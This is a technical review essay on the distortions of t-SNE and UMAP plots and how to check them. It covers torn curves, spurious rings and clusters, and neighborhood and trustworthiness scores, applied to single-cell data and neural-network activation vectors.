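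Some sets of points need roughly this many dimensions, but others need far fewer. If 10,000 points lie on a flat sheet, two dimensions preserve every distance exactly. Chari and Pachter's cells are somewhere in between, since the higher-dimensional PCA vectors largely kept the original ratios of largest to smallest distance. We can't tell from a worst-case figure how much a particular set of activation vectors loses in two dimensions.

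t-SNE and UMAP aim to preserve neighbors rather than distances, so a fairer test is whether a plane can preserve neighborhoods. Snoeck and colleagues treat the data as a graph that links neighboring points. A drawing preserves the graph if, for some radius r, linked points are less than r apart and all other pairs are at least r apart. They also study looser versions, in which the distances between linked points may overlap with those between unlinked points. They prove that for almost all graphs the number of dimensions must grow with log n, where n is the number of points, and that strong clusters in the data mostly don't remove this requirement.

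A flat plot cannot preserve all the distances around a hub, a point that is a neighbor of many others. Suppose one vector is a neighbor of 100 others that are not neighbors of each other. If neighbors are points within distance r, all 100 must be within r of the hub and more than r from one another, but a flat page has room for only five such points. Nielsen and colleagues found hubs like this among text vectors, so a plot of those vectors has to either move some of a hub's neighbors away from it or crowd unrelated texts together.

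The theorem is less relevant to any single plot than its summary suggests. "Almost all graphs" means graphs in which a coin toss decides each link, and the neighbor graphs of real data are much more orderly. For sparse random graphs with 10,000 points and 30 links each, the paper's formula gives a minimum of only about 1.6 dimensions, so it does not rule out two. The result does show that two dimensions will not suffice for datasets of every size. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what fraction of neighborhoods two dimensions can preserve, which readers of a plot would most like to know.

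### The reply

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, answered only the elephant argument. They reproduced the scores and agreed that the elephant's matched those of t-SNE and UMAP. They objected that both scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. A PCA plot had the best values for both scores, although many cell types overlapped in it.

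They added four scores that measure neighborhoods and the separation of types, using 10 neighbors per cell:

- Neighbor accuracy was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP on all three datasets, and below 62% for PCA and the elephant.
- Neighbor recall was above 15% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 5% for the other two. No method reached 40%.
- The silhouette score of the cell types in the plot was more than 0.3 higher for t-SNE and UMAP.
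- Adjusted mutual information, which measures how well clusters found in the plot match the cell types, was more than 0.25 higher.

The accuracy result is the most convincing of these. It shows that a cell's position is a good guide to its type in a t-SNE or UMAP plot but not in the elephant. The silhouette result is harder to interpret, because the score was also much higher in the plots than in the gene space. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are too concentrated to be worth preserving. But Bergam and colleagues' impostor datasets showed that a high score in the plot does not establish how different the cells are.

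The labels are also a problem, because the original studies had assigned cell types by clustering the same gene data, which could favor methods built on neighbors. Chari and Pachter point out that common software packages pass the same neighbor graph to both the clustering algorithm and the plotting algorithm, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. To avoid this problem, Lause and colleagues simulated a dataset with known classes, modeled on one of the real datasets. PCA again preserved distances best, and only t-SNE and UMAP separated the classes. This answers the concern about circular labels but doesn't address invented clusters, because every class in the simulation was real.

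One disagreement remains, about how accurately cell labels can be predicted from the plots. Chari and Pachter hid the labels of 30% of the cells and predicted them from each cell's 50 nearest neighbors. The predictions were consistently worse in two dimensions than in higher-dimensional versions of the data. Lause and colleagues found that predictions from the plots were about as accurate as those from the gene space, or more accurate. The conflicting results could be due to dataset size or to the number of neighbors used, which also differed. Chari and Pachter's test included datasets of 41,580 to 292,495 cells, while Lause and colleagues used three datasets with fewer than 7,000 cells each.

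### The same numbers, read differently

On neighborhoods, the two papers look further apart than they are, because they report different measures. If two lists of k neighbors share a fraction R, they have R·k cells in common and (2 − R)·k distinct cells between them, so

Jaccard distance = 1 − R/(2 − R)

With 30 neighbors and a recall of 0.4, a cell's neighbors in the plot and its true nearest neighbors share 12 cells out of 48 distinct ones, so the Jaccard distance is 0.75. A recall of 0.15 corresponds to a Jaccard distance of 0.92, and a Jaccard distance above 0.7 corresponds to a recall below about 0.46. The comparison is approximate because one paper uses 10 neighbors and the other 30, but in both, most of a cell's neighbors in the plot are not its true nearest neighbors.

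They dispute how much this matters. The false neighbors are nearly always cells of the same type, so accuracy can be above 90% while recall is below 40%. A reader can use the plot to identify the type of cell in a region, but should search the original vectors to find the cells most similar to a given one.

Lause and colleagues' reply didn't challenge Chari and Pachter's results on distances between cell types, the spread within them and the mixing of datasets, so those results stand. Chari and Pachter's claim that the elephant is "quantitatively similar in terms of fidelity" to t-SNE and UMAP holds only for the two scores they chose. Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and that nobody should run further calculations on the two-dimensional positions. They still disagree about using the plots to explore data, which Chari and Pachter call counterproductive and Lause and colleagues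 recommend.

### Exploration and confirmation

de Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, take up this last question. They use a distinction from the statistician John Tukey between exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns and suggests hypotheses, and confirmatory analysis, which tests them. They compare a two-dimensional plot to a microscope, and mention cases where one led them to something unexpected, such as clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. Plots have also exposed duplicated samples and incorrect labels. But they advise against using a plot to support definitive scientific statements, and recommend removing the tick marks from t-SNE and UMAP axes, because ticks suggest that readers can measure distances.

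They also note that critics judge these plots more harshly than clustering, which arguably distorts data more by forcing every point into a discrete group. They say this is because a visual impression is immediate and hard to ignore, even for someone who knows it may be wrong.

Chari and Pachter don't accept that t-SNE and UMAP plots work as exploratory tools. A histogram shows a property that the viewer can name in advance, but viewers of a t-SNE or UMAP plot don't know which features come from the data, so they end up exploring the method as well as the data. Chari and Pachter would treat such plots as cartoons to show after the analysis. They prefer displays with a stated purpose, such as heat maps of gene activity for clusters and tree diagrams for the relationships between them. The same advice works for activation vectors. For 20 groups, a table can hold all 190 distances between the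 group averages exactly, and a reader can view it as a heat map.

I think this disagreement depends on how easily a pattern can be checked. Retractions are on record, so a false lead from that plot would have wasted a few minutes. But a pattern that can't be checked easily is likely to be reported as a finding.

### What people do with the plots

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers from visual analytics, a field that builds interactive tools for data analysis. They sorted the uses of two-dimensional plots into seven tasks. Based on earlier benchmarks and user studies, they rated t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding neighbors, outliers and clusters. They rated PCA and multidimensional scaling as better for judging distances between points, distances between clusters, the separation of labeled classes, and cluster density.

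t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. Papers mostly used suitable methods for the first three tasks and did much worse on the other four, where many relied on t-SNE or UMAP anyway. About 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. The pattern was similar among papers published after well-known guides to t-SNE (2016) and UMAP (2019) had warned against these readings.

Jeon and colleagues then interviewed 12 researchers who use such plots. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to make the plot easy to interpret or nice to look at. Three chose UMAP partly because they expected reviewers to question a less familiar method. Two had asked ChatGPT which method to use. In separate interviews, five of eight specialists in these methods said the well-made software for t-SNE and UMAP was partly to blame, because it makes alternatives seem like more trouble.

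The review counts mismatches between a method and a task, so it doesn't show how many of the papers reached a wrong conclusion. About half the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were also mismatches. One of the ratings seems to conflict with Bergam and colleagues' finding that t-SNE hides outliers, points that are far from everything else. This may be because the tasks differ. In the user study behind the rating, people decided whether a dot belonged to a cluster, and cluster membership is easier to show on a page than extreme distance.

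### Whether densMAP and UMATO repair sizes and densities

UMAP can hide differences in the size and density of clusters. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a test on two clouds of 500 points in two dimensions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. UMAP drew them with similar sizes and densities.

densMAP, a variant of UMAP by Narayan, Berger and Cho, tries to restore such differences. It computes a local radius for each point, which is a kind of average distance to its neighbors, in the original space and on the page. It then adds a term to UMAP's objective that rewards a high correlation between the logarithms of the two radii. A point in a sparse region therefore tends to get more room on the page.

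A densMAP plot can show which group is more spread out but not by how much. If two groups each have a constant radius, the correlation is perfect whenever the looser group is drawn looser, by whatever factor. This matters for activation vectors because their distances may be nearly equal, and groups with neighbor distances of 88 and 90 could look as different as groups with 9 and 90. The added term also depends only on each point's immediate surroundings, so it does not measure the gaps between islands.

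UMATO, from Jeon's own group, aims to improve the overall arrangement of the plot. It first places a set of well-connected hub points, taking all pairs of hubs into account, and then fits the remaining points around them. In an example with two-dimensional data, Jeon and colleagues show that densMAP and UMATO preserve both distances and densities better than t-SNE and UMAP. But two-dimensional data are the easiest case, because a perfect plot exists. Chari and Pachter also tested densMAP and its t-SNE counterpart on real cells, and the Picasso drawings scored about as well as these methods on distances between cell types and spread within them.

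Both variants are reasonable choices when the plot is meant to show density. But a researcher who wants to compare the spread of two groups of activation vectors can calculate the average distance between vectors in each group in the original space and report the two numbers.

### From cells to activation vectors

The geometric limits apply to any set of points, including activation vectors. The low recall carries over to them too. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, the recalls of 0.26 for t-SNE and 0.08 for UMAP correspond to Jaccard distances of about 0.85 and 0.96. UMAP thus did worse there than on any single-cell dataset in Lause and colleagues' test, although the Wikipedia dataset is about 70 times larger than their largest.

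The defense that false neighbors don't matter is weaker for neural representations than for single-cell data. Gene counts are noisy, so which of several similar cells is measured as the nearest depends partly on chance, and replacing that cell with another loses little. Activation vectors have no measurement error, so replacing one neighbor with another may lose real information.

The larger difference is in the labels. Biologists know many cell types from decades of other work, and they have marker genes, which are active mainly in one type. B cells, for example, express the genes CD79A and MS4A1. If an unexpected island appears in a plot, a biologist can check which marker genes its cells express and look for those cells in the tissue. Some labels don't depend on the gene counts. In one of the datasets Chari and Pachter used, 96 groups of cells had received different drug combinations,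 and DNA barcodes recorded each cell's group.

Researchers can label token activations from the text alone, without using the activation vectors. The labels can be the word itself, the language, the position in the text or the subject of the document. Researchers can then measure neighbor accuracy as Lause and colleagues did. A high score still needs careful interpretation, since vectors from early layers may group by word simply because they mostly encode the word.

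Decoder directions usually have no comparable reference, because there is no independent list of the features a model should have, as there is for blood cell types. A feature's label typically comes from a person or a language model that has read the texts on which the feature is most active. If a researcher names a cluster "biology features" after looking at the plot, the name is not evidence that the cluster is real, because people can find a common theme in many arbitrary collections of features. It would be better to write the labels from the texts alone, before anyone has seen the plot, and then check whether adjacent dots share a label more often than random pairs do.

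## Reading curves, rings and gaps: how continuous shapes are broken or invented

Many claims about neural representations concern a continuous shape, such as a circle of weekdays or a line of numbers. Lause and colleagues' defense of t-SNE and UMAP doesn't cover these claims, because their scores measured only neighborhoods and the separation of cell types. A plot can place nearly every dot among dots of its own type and still cut a curve in two. It can also show a ring when the data have no circular structure.

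### How a curve tears

Suppose activation vectors lie 1 unit apart along a curve, except for one gap of 20 units. With 15 neighbors, a vector at the edge of the gap links only to vectors on its own side, at distances from 1 to 15. With 30 neighbors, five or six of its links cross the gap. If no links cross, the two parts drift apart like any unconnected groups.

t-SNE can also tear a curve that has links everywhere, because one very long link costs it little. Leaving out constants, a link of length d on the page adds log(1 + d²) to t-SNE's loss, while the older SNE adds d². Suppose a chain of 100 equally strong links has to span 100 units. If every link has length 1, the t-SNE cost is 100 × log 2, or 69. If one link takes the whole 100 units and the rest have length 0, the cost is only 9.2. Under SNE, the even chain costs 100 and the torn one 10,000.

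In practice each point has links to many others, so a tear stretches more than one link, but the stretched links make up a smaller share of the total as the dataset grows. On a curve of 1,000 points, each linked to the 45 nearest on each side, about 2.3% of all links cross any given place. With 100,000 points, about 0.023% do.

In *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed t-SNE as the number of points grows without limit. They proved that when t-SNE draws one-dimensional data on a line, there is exactly one smooth best plot, but infinitely many plots with cuts are just as good. In this limit, attraction depends only on how much the plot stretches the data at each place, and repulsion depends only on how densely the dots lie. Cutting the line and sliding one piece to an empty part of the plot changes neither the stretching nor the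 density, so the objective doesn't determine where to cut the line or whether to cut it at all. Those outcomes depend on the starting positions and chance.

When the data have more dimensions than the page, as they always do in interpretability, no plot minimizes the limiting objective, because breaking the plot into finer fragments keeps lowering it. Modestly strengthening the attraction restores a minimum. These results explain why t-SNE tends to fragment continuous shapes, but they don't predict where a plot of a few thousand vectors will tear. *FUnc-SNE* (2025) attributes the fragmentation to the mismatch between t-SNE's Gaussian and heavy-tailed curves, which "fragments manifolds like dry soil".

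Any method that flattens a torus onto a page has to tear or fold it, as with a sphere. A torus is the doughnut-shaped surface that two independent cyclic quantities, such as weekday and month, would form. A circle fits on a page without a cut, so any cut in its plot comes from the method. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, ran t-SNE on 1,000 points from a plain circle with a random start and default settings, apart from a longer early exaggeration phase. The plot was a curve whose two ends didn't meet. They note that tuning the settings can easily close the loop. The distortion was worse for spheres in higher dimensions, and on a sphere in five dimensions, points that were far apart in the data were already mixed together in the plot.

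### The Swiss roll and the developing embryo

A Swiss roll is a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. It's a common test because unrolling the sheet gives a perfect two-dimensional plot. Chari and Pachter ran UMAP on one with several values of n_neighbors, and no plot recovered the sheet. The plots showed separate islands at some values but not others, and UMAP scrambled each point's neighbors, more so when the roll was tighter. In *Understanding and Improving UMAP with Geometric and Topological Priors* (2026), standard UMAP also broke the roll into several disconnected parts, while a variant that accounts for curvature largely kept it whole.

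On a rolled sheet, too few neighbors leave sparsely sampled stretches without links, and too many link separate layers. In a standard Swiss roll, neighboring layers are about 6.3 units apart. If the sheet has one point per unit of area, a point's 15 nearest neighbors lie within about 2.2 units, on its own layer. Its 150 nearest would need a radius of 6.9, so some would come from the next layer, and those links would pull together parts of the sheet that are far apart along its surface. If the roll is tight or the data are sparse, there may be no neighborhood size that avoids both problems. For real activation vectors, nobody knows the layer spacing in advance.

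Chari and Pachter also tested continuity in the paths that cells follow as they develop. Biologists use a technique called RNA velocity to estimate which way each cell's gene activity is changing, then draw arrows on the plot showing the direction of development. In one standard workflow, the arrows depend on which cells are neighbors in the two-dimensional plot. Chari and Pachter ran this workflow on UMAP plots with n_neighbors set to 17 and 50, and on t-SNE plots with perplexity set to the same values. Changing the setting could make a continuous path disappear, point it in the wrong direction or add a path that wasn't there before.

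Both values are ordinary choices, so a biologist could have published either picture. Part of the distortion comes from the workflow, which also averages over neighboring cells before drawing the arrows. The same caution applies to any calculation on activation vectors that uses positions in the plot, such as fitting a curve through the dots to order tokens along it. The order can change with the perplexity, so the curve should be fitted to the original vectors.

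### Where the map jumps

t-SNE has no rule for where a vector that wasn't in the data would go. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, supply one. They add a new vector, hold all the existing dots still and move only the new dot to the position with the lowest loss. Repeating this for every possible vector gives a map from the original space to the page, and they look for places where the map jumps.

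This works only if one extra vector barely moves the other dots. In tests with 1,000 to 5,000 points, the layout changed by 3% to 8%. Liu and colleagues started each second run from the first run's layout, so the tests show that a given plot is stable under small changes, but not that a fresh run would tear the data in the same place.

In one experiment, researchers looked for jumps by drawing 500 points from two overlapping normal clouds, running t-SNE, and moving a new point from the center of one cloud to the center of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, the new point's dot on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. The researchers call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity, because points with mixed membership end up inside well-separated clusters.

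A dot halfway between two clusters is unstable, like a ball on a saddle. The pull of a distant neighbor is roughly proportional to 1/d, where d is its distance from the dot, so the pull grows as the dot gets closer. If the clusters are at −10 and 10 and the dot is at 1, the nearer cluster pulls about 22% harder, which moves the dot closer and strengthens that pull further. Liu and colleagues proved that when a vector has nearly equal affinity for two distant clusters, the forces push its dot away from the midpoint, and even a tiny difference in affinity determines the direction.

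The other kind of jump, the fracture-inducing discontinuity, appears when the perplexity is too small. The loss then has many local minima, and each point settles in whichever one it reaches. The plot breaks into small separate groups at arbitrary places, even if the data have no clusters.

Liu and colleagues derived a score for each kind:

- The perturbation score shows how close a dot is to a jump between clusters. It shifts one vector by a chosen length along each of the first three principal components, in both directions, and records the farthest that its dot moves while all the others stay still.
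- The singularity score shows how likely a dot is to be part of a false small island. It is 1 divided by the smallest curvature of the loss at the dot's position. In a nearly flat valley, a tiny change in the vector moves the dot a long way, so the score is high.

They mostly used t-SNE in their experiments, but they report similar patterns for other methods and derive the singularity score for UMAP too. On a Swiss roll of 1,000 points, t-SNE with a perplexity of 150 split the sheet in two, and the dots with high perturbation scores lay exactly along the split. Two older diagnostic tools, EMBEDR and scDEED, rated most of the dots unreliable and so couldn't locate the split. A third, DynamicViz, found the right region but also flagged both ends of the roll.

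The test closest to interpretability used vectors of 512 numbers from ResNet-18, an image classifier. Liu and colleagues combined 2,000 photographs from the ten classes the network had learned with 1,000 pictures of textures, which belong to none of those classes. t-SNE placed some of the textures inside the clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. Within those clusters, the perturbation score separated textures from photographs with an average AUROC of 0.75, meaning that a random texture scored higher than a random photograph three times out of four. A kernel PCA method designed to detect unfamiliar inputs reached 0.70. The perturbation scores also correlated with the classifier's own uncertainty, at 0.49 to 0.64. They are useful for choosing which dots to inspect, but too weak to judge any single dot.

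The singularity score helps in choosing a perplexity. Liu and colleagues average the highest 5% of scores at each perplexity. As perplexity increases, this average falls steeply and then levels off, and they recommend a value around the bend in the curve. That value was 25 for 421 mouse stem cells and 95 for 3,618 mouse brain cells, both well above 1% of the number of cells.

These scores are hard to apply to large sets of activations for two reasons. The exact perturbation score took 35 seconds per dot on a laptop for 5,000 vectors, or about two days for the whole plot, though shortcuts cut this to about half a second per dot. More seriously, the score tests perturbations only along the three directions in which the data vary most. If the two sides of a gap differ along some other direction, as they may when those three hold only a few percent of the variance, the score can stay low even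 at a real tear.

### Rings that t-SNE makes by itself

Zhang and Steinerberger (2021), in *t-SNE, Forceful Colorings and Mean Field Limits*, asked what t-SNE does with a single cluster that has no internal structure. They replaced the affinities with a random graph in which each of n points has links to exactly k others. In such a graph, any two large sets of points have about as many links between them as any other two sets of the same sizes. The loss therefore depends almost entirely on how the dots are spread over the page, and up to constants it is

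log( average of 1/(1 + d²) ) + average of log(1 + d²)

where both averages run over all pairs of dots. This sum is never negative, and it is zero only if all the dots coincide. On average, then, the forces shrink the cluster to a point.

Chance prevents a complete collapse. The links in a random graph are never perfectly even, so t-SNE can lower the loss slightly by spreading the dots to suit the unevenness. For a small arrangement that is symmetric around a center, with r as a dot's distance from that center, the loss becomes approximately

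2·avg(r⁴) − c·√( 2·avg(r⁴) + 4·avg(r²)² )

where c is proportional to 1/√(k·n). For a given average of r⁴, the loss is lowest when the average of r² is as large as possible, and that happens when all the dots have the same r. Dots that are all equally far from the center form a ring. Its radius is proportional to √c, so it shrinks as (k·n)^(−1/4).

Zhang and Steinerberger obtained such rings using 40,000 points and k values of 40, 400 and 4,000. With k at 4,000, the ring was about 0.1 units across. In further simulations in *t-SNE, Forceful Colorings and Mean Field Limits*, the measured loss was close to its predicted average, which supports treating the graph as nearly even.

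The argument assumes that the arrangement is symmetric and that k is a fixed share of n. When Zhang and Steinerberger decided each link at random, so that points had slightly different numbers of links, the rings were much less clear. Two clusters seemed to give two discs. Most plots of activations won't meet the argument's assumptions, because activation vectors have hubs and a perplexity of 30 is a tiny share of 100,000 vectors. The plots most likely to meet them show a small set of near-equidistant vectors, with a perplexity that is a large part of the sample.

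Li and Mossel cover the extreme version of that case, where all the vectors are exactly equidistant or the perplexity is at least n − 1. The best possible t-SNE plot then puts every dot in the same place. The ring comes from small random differences that are unrelated to anything circular in the data.

A researcher who sees a ring in a t-SNE plot of activations can rule this explanation in or out fairly easily by checking the ring's size and the order of its points. Plotting software enlarges any picture to fill the page, so a ring 0.1 units across looks as large as one 100 units across. It's worth reading the coordinates before removing the tick marks from the axes. Random links would not be expected to place January, February and March in sequence, so a ring that follows a known cyclic order needs a different explanation.

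### Seven weekdays

A circle in the data can also fail to appear in the plot. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 10, and a researcher collects 100 tokens of each day. Two tokens of the same day are about 3 apart, because their contexts differ. The centers of two different days are 8.7 apart if the days are adjacent, 15.6 if they are two days apart, and 19.5 if they are three days apart.

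Each token is surrounded by 99 others from the same day of the week. The 15 neighbors that UMAP uses are therefore all from that day, as are the 90 that t-SNE uses at a perplexity of 30. Because there are no affinities between days, both methods produce seven islands whose arrangement comes from the starting positions. Only one of the 360 possible orders of seven islands in a loop, counting rotations and reflections as the same, matches the calendar.

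Raising t-SNE's perplexity above the size of each day's group forces links between days. At a perplexity of 150, about 11% of each token's affinity goes to the two adjacent days and almost none to the others. These links join the days in a cycle, which is enough to close the ring if the starting positions don't put the days in the wrong order.

Collecting fewer tokens has the same effect. With 10 tokens per day and a perplexity of 30, each token has only nine others from its own day, and about 41% of its affinity goes to the adjacent days. So if two researchers study the same model with the same settings, one could get a ring and the other seven separate islands, just because the second collected ten times as many tokens.

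A larger n_neighbors doesn't help UMAP here. A point's affinities to its k neighbors must sum to log₂ k, which is only 7.2 for k = 150. The 99 tokens of the same day are almost equally close and use up nearly all of that sum, so the links to other days have practically no weight.

The simplest way to reveal the circle is to average the 100 vectors for each day and run PCA on the seven averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between contexts. t-SNE is a poor choice for only seven points, since any perplexity of 6 or more gives Li and Mossel's collapse. A round PCA plot is weak evidence of a circle by itself. Seven equidistant points can also look like a regular heptagon when projected onto a suitable plane, so the distances and the variance matter as well. The table compares three arrangements. A private offset is a component, here of length 10, in a direction that belongs to one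 day alone.

| Arrangement of the seven averages | Distance 1, 2 and 3 days apart | Variance in first two components |
|---|---|---|
| Circle only | 8.7, 15.6, 19.5 | 100% |
| Private offsets only | 14.1, 14.1, 14.1 | 33% |
| Circle and private offsets | 16.6, 21.1, 24.1 | 69% |

If the distances between the averages grow with the number of days separating them, and their order matches the calendar, the averages are arranged in a cycle. With real activations, the mixed case in the bottom row seems the most plausible.

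### What a gap or a bridge justifies

A gap in a t-SNE or UMAP plot is little more than a reason to check the original space. The researcher can count the nearest-neighbor links in the original space that cross the gap. A large count means that the plot has torn a continuous shape, as when t-SNE cuts open a circle whose two ends still share many links. If no links cross, the researcher can measure the distance from each vector at the edge to the nearest vector on the other side, and compare it with the usual spacing on its own side. A much larger distance means that the sample has a real gap, although more inputs might still fill it.

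Even a real gap may not be evidence against a continuous shape. There is no day between Monday and Tuesday, so more text would not fill the gap between their clusters, but the centers of the day clusters can still lie on a circle. A second plot made with Isomap or PHATE would be useful here, as long as the neighborhoods are large enough to connect the clusters.

A bridge, meaning a band of dots that joins two islands, is somewhat better evidence. Liu and colleagues showed that a lone intermediate vector tends to end up in one of the clusters, so a band usually needs many intermediate vectors that are neighbors of one another. But bridges can also be false. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists non-existent trajectories as a known fault of both t-SNE and UMAP, and a neighborhood large enough to reach the next layer of a Swiss roll could create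 a false bridge.

To check a bridge, the researcher can follow it from one end to the other and see whether each vector's nearest neighbors in the original space include some a little farther along. Repeating this with a smaller neighborhood removes many of the shortcuts. If the chain remains unbroken, the data contain vectors that lead gradually from one group to the other. This doesn't show that the model moves along this path when it processes text. A bridge between French and English tokens, for example, could consist of names and numbers that appear in both languages.

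## Measuring how far a particular plot can be trusted

Checking a gap or a bridge in the original space tests only that one feature. Several scores can measure how much of the original arrangement the whole plot has kept, but none has an agreed passing threshold. de Bodt and colleagues note that the best score any plot could reach on a given dataset is usually unknown, so the scores are better for comparing plots than for deciding whether one plot is good enough. They are easier to interpret alongside the score expected by chance and the score for control data without groups or curves.

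### Neighbor recall at several sizes

A researcher can start with neighbor recall for 10, 100 and 1,000 neighbors. Each of 10,000 vectors has 9,999 possible neighbors, so a random arrangement of dots has an expected recall of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 at these sizes. A recall of 0.15 with 10 neighbors is 150 times chance and still loses 85% of the neighbors. With 1,000 neighbors, 0.15 is barely better than chance. To make the sizes comparable, de Bodt and colleagues rescale the recall Q(k) as

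R(k) = ((n − 1)·Q(k) − k) / (n − 1 − k)

which is 0 for a random arrangement and 1 for a perfect one. A recall of 0.15 becomes 0.149 with 10 neighbors and 0.056 with 1,000. They also average R(k) over all sizes, giving small neighborhoods more weight. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, this average was 0.21 for t-SNE, 0.13 for UMAP and 0.06 for PCA. The calculation is feasible for large datasets because a sample is enough. They took 1,000 random paragraphs and found the exact neighbors of each among all 485,859.

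### Trustworthiness and continuity

Recall treats a false neighbor the same way whether it is really the 11th nearest point or the 5,000th. Two scores proposed by Kaski and colleagues take the difference into account. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) gives the first as

Trustworthiness = 1 − 2/(n·k·(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i,j) − k)

The inner sum runs over the false neighbors of point i, which are among its k nearest points in the plot but not in the original space. The term r(i,j) is j's rank by distance from i in the original space, so the 500th nearest point has rank 500. The factor in front of the sums scales the score so that the worst possible plot gets 0.

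Continuity is computed like trustworthiness, but with the two spaces swapped. Its sum runs over the missing neighbors, which are near i in the original space but not in the plot, and r(i,j) is the rank of neighbor j by distance from i in the plot. Trustworthiness falls when a plot puts unrelated groups on top of each other, as PCA often does, while continuity falls when a plot splits a group into pieces.

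Both scores can be high even for poor plots. With 10,000 points and 10 neighbors, the largest possible trustworthiness penalty per point is 99,845. If a plot replaced all ten neighbors of every point with points that are about 500th nearest in the original space, the penalty would be about 4,900 per point, so trustworthiness would be about 0.95 even though recall would be zero. A random arrangement scores about 0.5.

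Averages can also hide a serious local error. Suppose 10,000 points lie evenly on a circle, and a plot cuts the circle and straightens it into a line. Only the ten points closest to the cut lose any of their 10 nearest neighbors, and together they lose 30 out of 100,000. Recall and continuity are both about 0.9997, even though the plot shows a line where the data form a loop. With 1,000 neighbors, recall drops to 0.975, which is one reason to use several neighborhood sizes.

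### Group scores in both spaces

If the vectors have labels, the researcher can compute the silhouette score twice, once with the original distances and once with the distances in the plot. For example, if the scores are 0.03 and 0.60, t-SNE or UMAP has added nearly all of the visible separation. The 0.03 may still reflect a real difference, since real groups can have low scores in high dimensions. To check, the researcher can repeatedly shuffle the labels and recompute the score with the original distances. If none of the shuffled scores comes close to 0.03, the labels correspond to a real difference in the vectors.

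The silhouette score assumes that groups are compact blobs. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller, 2026) tested it on points from five nested spheres. A UMAP plot got the best score, even though it showed the spheres as separate blobs instead of nested.

The arrangement of the groups needs its own score. The researcher averages the vectors in each group, computes the distances between the averages, does the same for the positions on the page, and correlates the two lists. This score has weaknesses too:

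- Few groups give few distances. Five groups have only ten, so a moderate correlation can easily arise by chance.
- Small groups look too far away. In 4,096 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, the averages of two groups of 20 vectors are about 20 apart even if the groups have the same true center. For groups of 1,000, the figure is about 3. Drawing equally many vectors from each group mostly removes the problem.
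- An average can misrepresent its group. The five nested spheres share a center, and a score based on group centers ranked a random projection first.

Gunaratne and colleagues propose comparing angles instead. Their index takes one point from one group and two from another, and compares the angle at the first point in the original space with the same angle in the plot. On the spheres, the method that did best was one they had trained to minimize this index, so its result isn't independent evidence. The index may also be uninformative for near-equidistant vectors, because any three of them form a nearly equilateral triangle, so almost every angle is close to 60 degrees.

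### Circular labels and conflicting scores

A group score is circular if the labels come from the plot. *Manifold Learning for Personalized and Label-Free Detection of Cardiac Arrhythmias* (2025) clusters the two-dimensional positions and then computes the silhouette score of those clusters. This measures how compact the clusters are in the plot, which the plotting method largely determines. Even points spread evenly along a line, with no gap between them, get a silhouette score of about 0.63 if each half is labeled as a cluster. Clustering the same neighbor graph that the plot uses is a subtler version of the problem, familiar from genomics.

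Labels from an independent source avoid this, but they may not match the groups in the data. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* describes a six-class dataset whose affinities suggested only three clusters. The plot mixed some of the classes, but the labels were a poor standard for judging it. *KG-Neighbor* (2026) points out that a mismatch between a dot's label and its neighbors' labels doesn't settle which class is correct, because the item may be ambiguous or mislabeled.

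A low neighbor accuracy can also come from the vectors rather than the plot. *MAPLE* (Huang, Fujiwara et al., 2026) compares UMAP with a new variant that learns the neighbor graph. On photographs from ten classes, given as raw pixels, accuracy was 0.26 for UMAP and 0.30 for the variant. Pixel distances are a poor guide to what a photograph shows, so a plot based on them can't be expected to do well. Comparing the plot's accuracy with the accuracy in the original space shows how much the plot lost.

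Different scores can favor different plots. On handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues clustered each plot and measured how well the clusters matched the digits. The variant scored higher than UMAP on one measure of agreement (0.81 to 0.75) and lower on another (0.79 to 0.81). The choice between scores for distances and scores for neighborhoods matters even more. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, the correlation between original distances and page distances was 0.63 for metric multidimensional scaling and 0.27 for t-SNE. But metric multidimensional scaling had a recall of 0.00, and its plot was the fuzzy cloud described earlier. Researchers should therefore choose the score that matches their claim before they see the results. Jeon and colleagues mention a Python library that collects many of these scores, which makes it easy to compute them all but also to report only the favorable ones.

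### Scores for single points

In *A novel metric reveals previously unrecognized distortion in dimensionality reduction*, Cooley, Hamilton and colleagues (2021) compute the Jaccard distance between each point's 20 nearest neighbors before and after the reduction, then average these distances. Coloring each dot by its own distance, rather than averaging, shows where a plot is unreliable.

One study tested methods on simulated spheres that can be reduced to fewer dimensions without any loss. It drew 1,000 points from a sphere in, for example, 20 dimensions and added 80 zeros to each vector. Dropping the zeros recovers the data exactly, and PCA found this solution. The study scored each method by the average Jaccard distance, which measures how much each point's set of 20 nearest neighbors changes, from 0 (no change) to 1 (all replaced). t-SNE generally scored above 0.75 even when it was allowed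 all 20 dimensions, so reduction to two dimensions can't explain its failure. Some of the lost neighbors may matter little, because the score is the same whether a point's 20th nearest neighbor is replaced by the 21st nearest or by the farthest point.

On about 24,000 cells from the freshwater polyp hydra, the t-SNE and UMAP plots had average distances of about 0.9, which corresponds to a recall of about 0.18. Much of this loss occurred before plotting, since reducing the gene vectors to any number of principal components from 1 to 100 already gave distances of at least 0.85. Recall computed against the PCA output leaves this loss out, so anyone who runs PCA first should compute recall against the full vectors.

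Cooley and colleagues also report that the distance for both plots stayed above 0.75 until the neighborhoods held about 12,000 cells, and they conclude that the distortion is not just local. Two random halves of a dataset have a Jaccard distance of 0.67, so at that scale the plots did no better than a random arrangement. A reader who doesn't know the chance value could mistake 0.75 for an improvement on 0.9.

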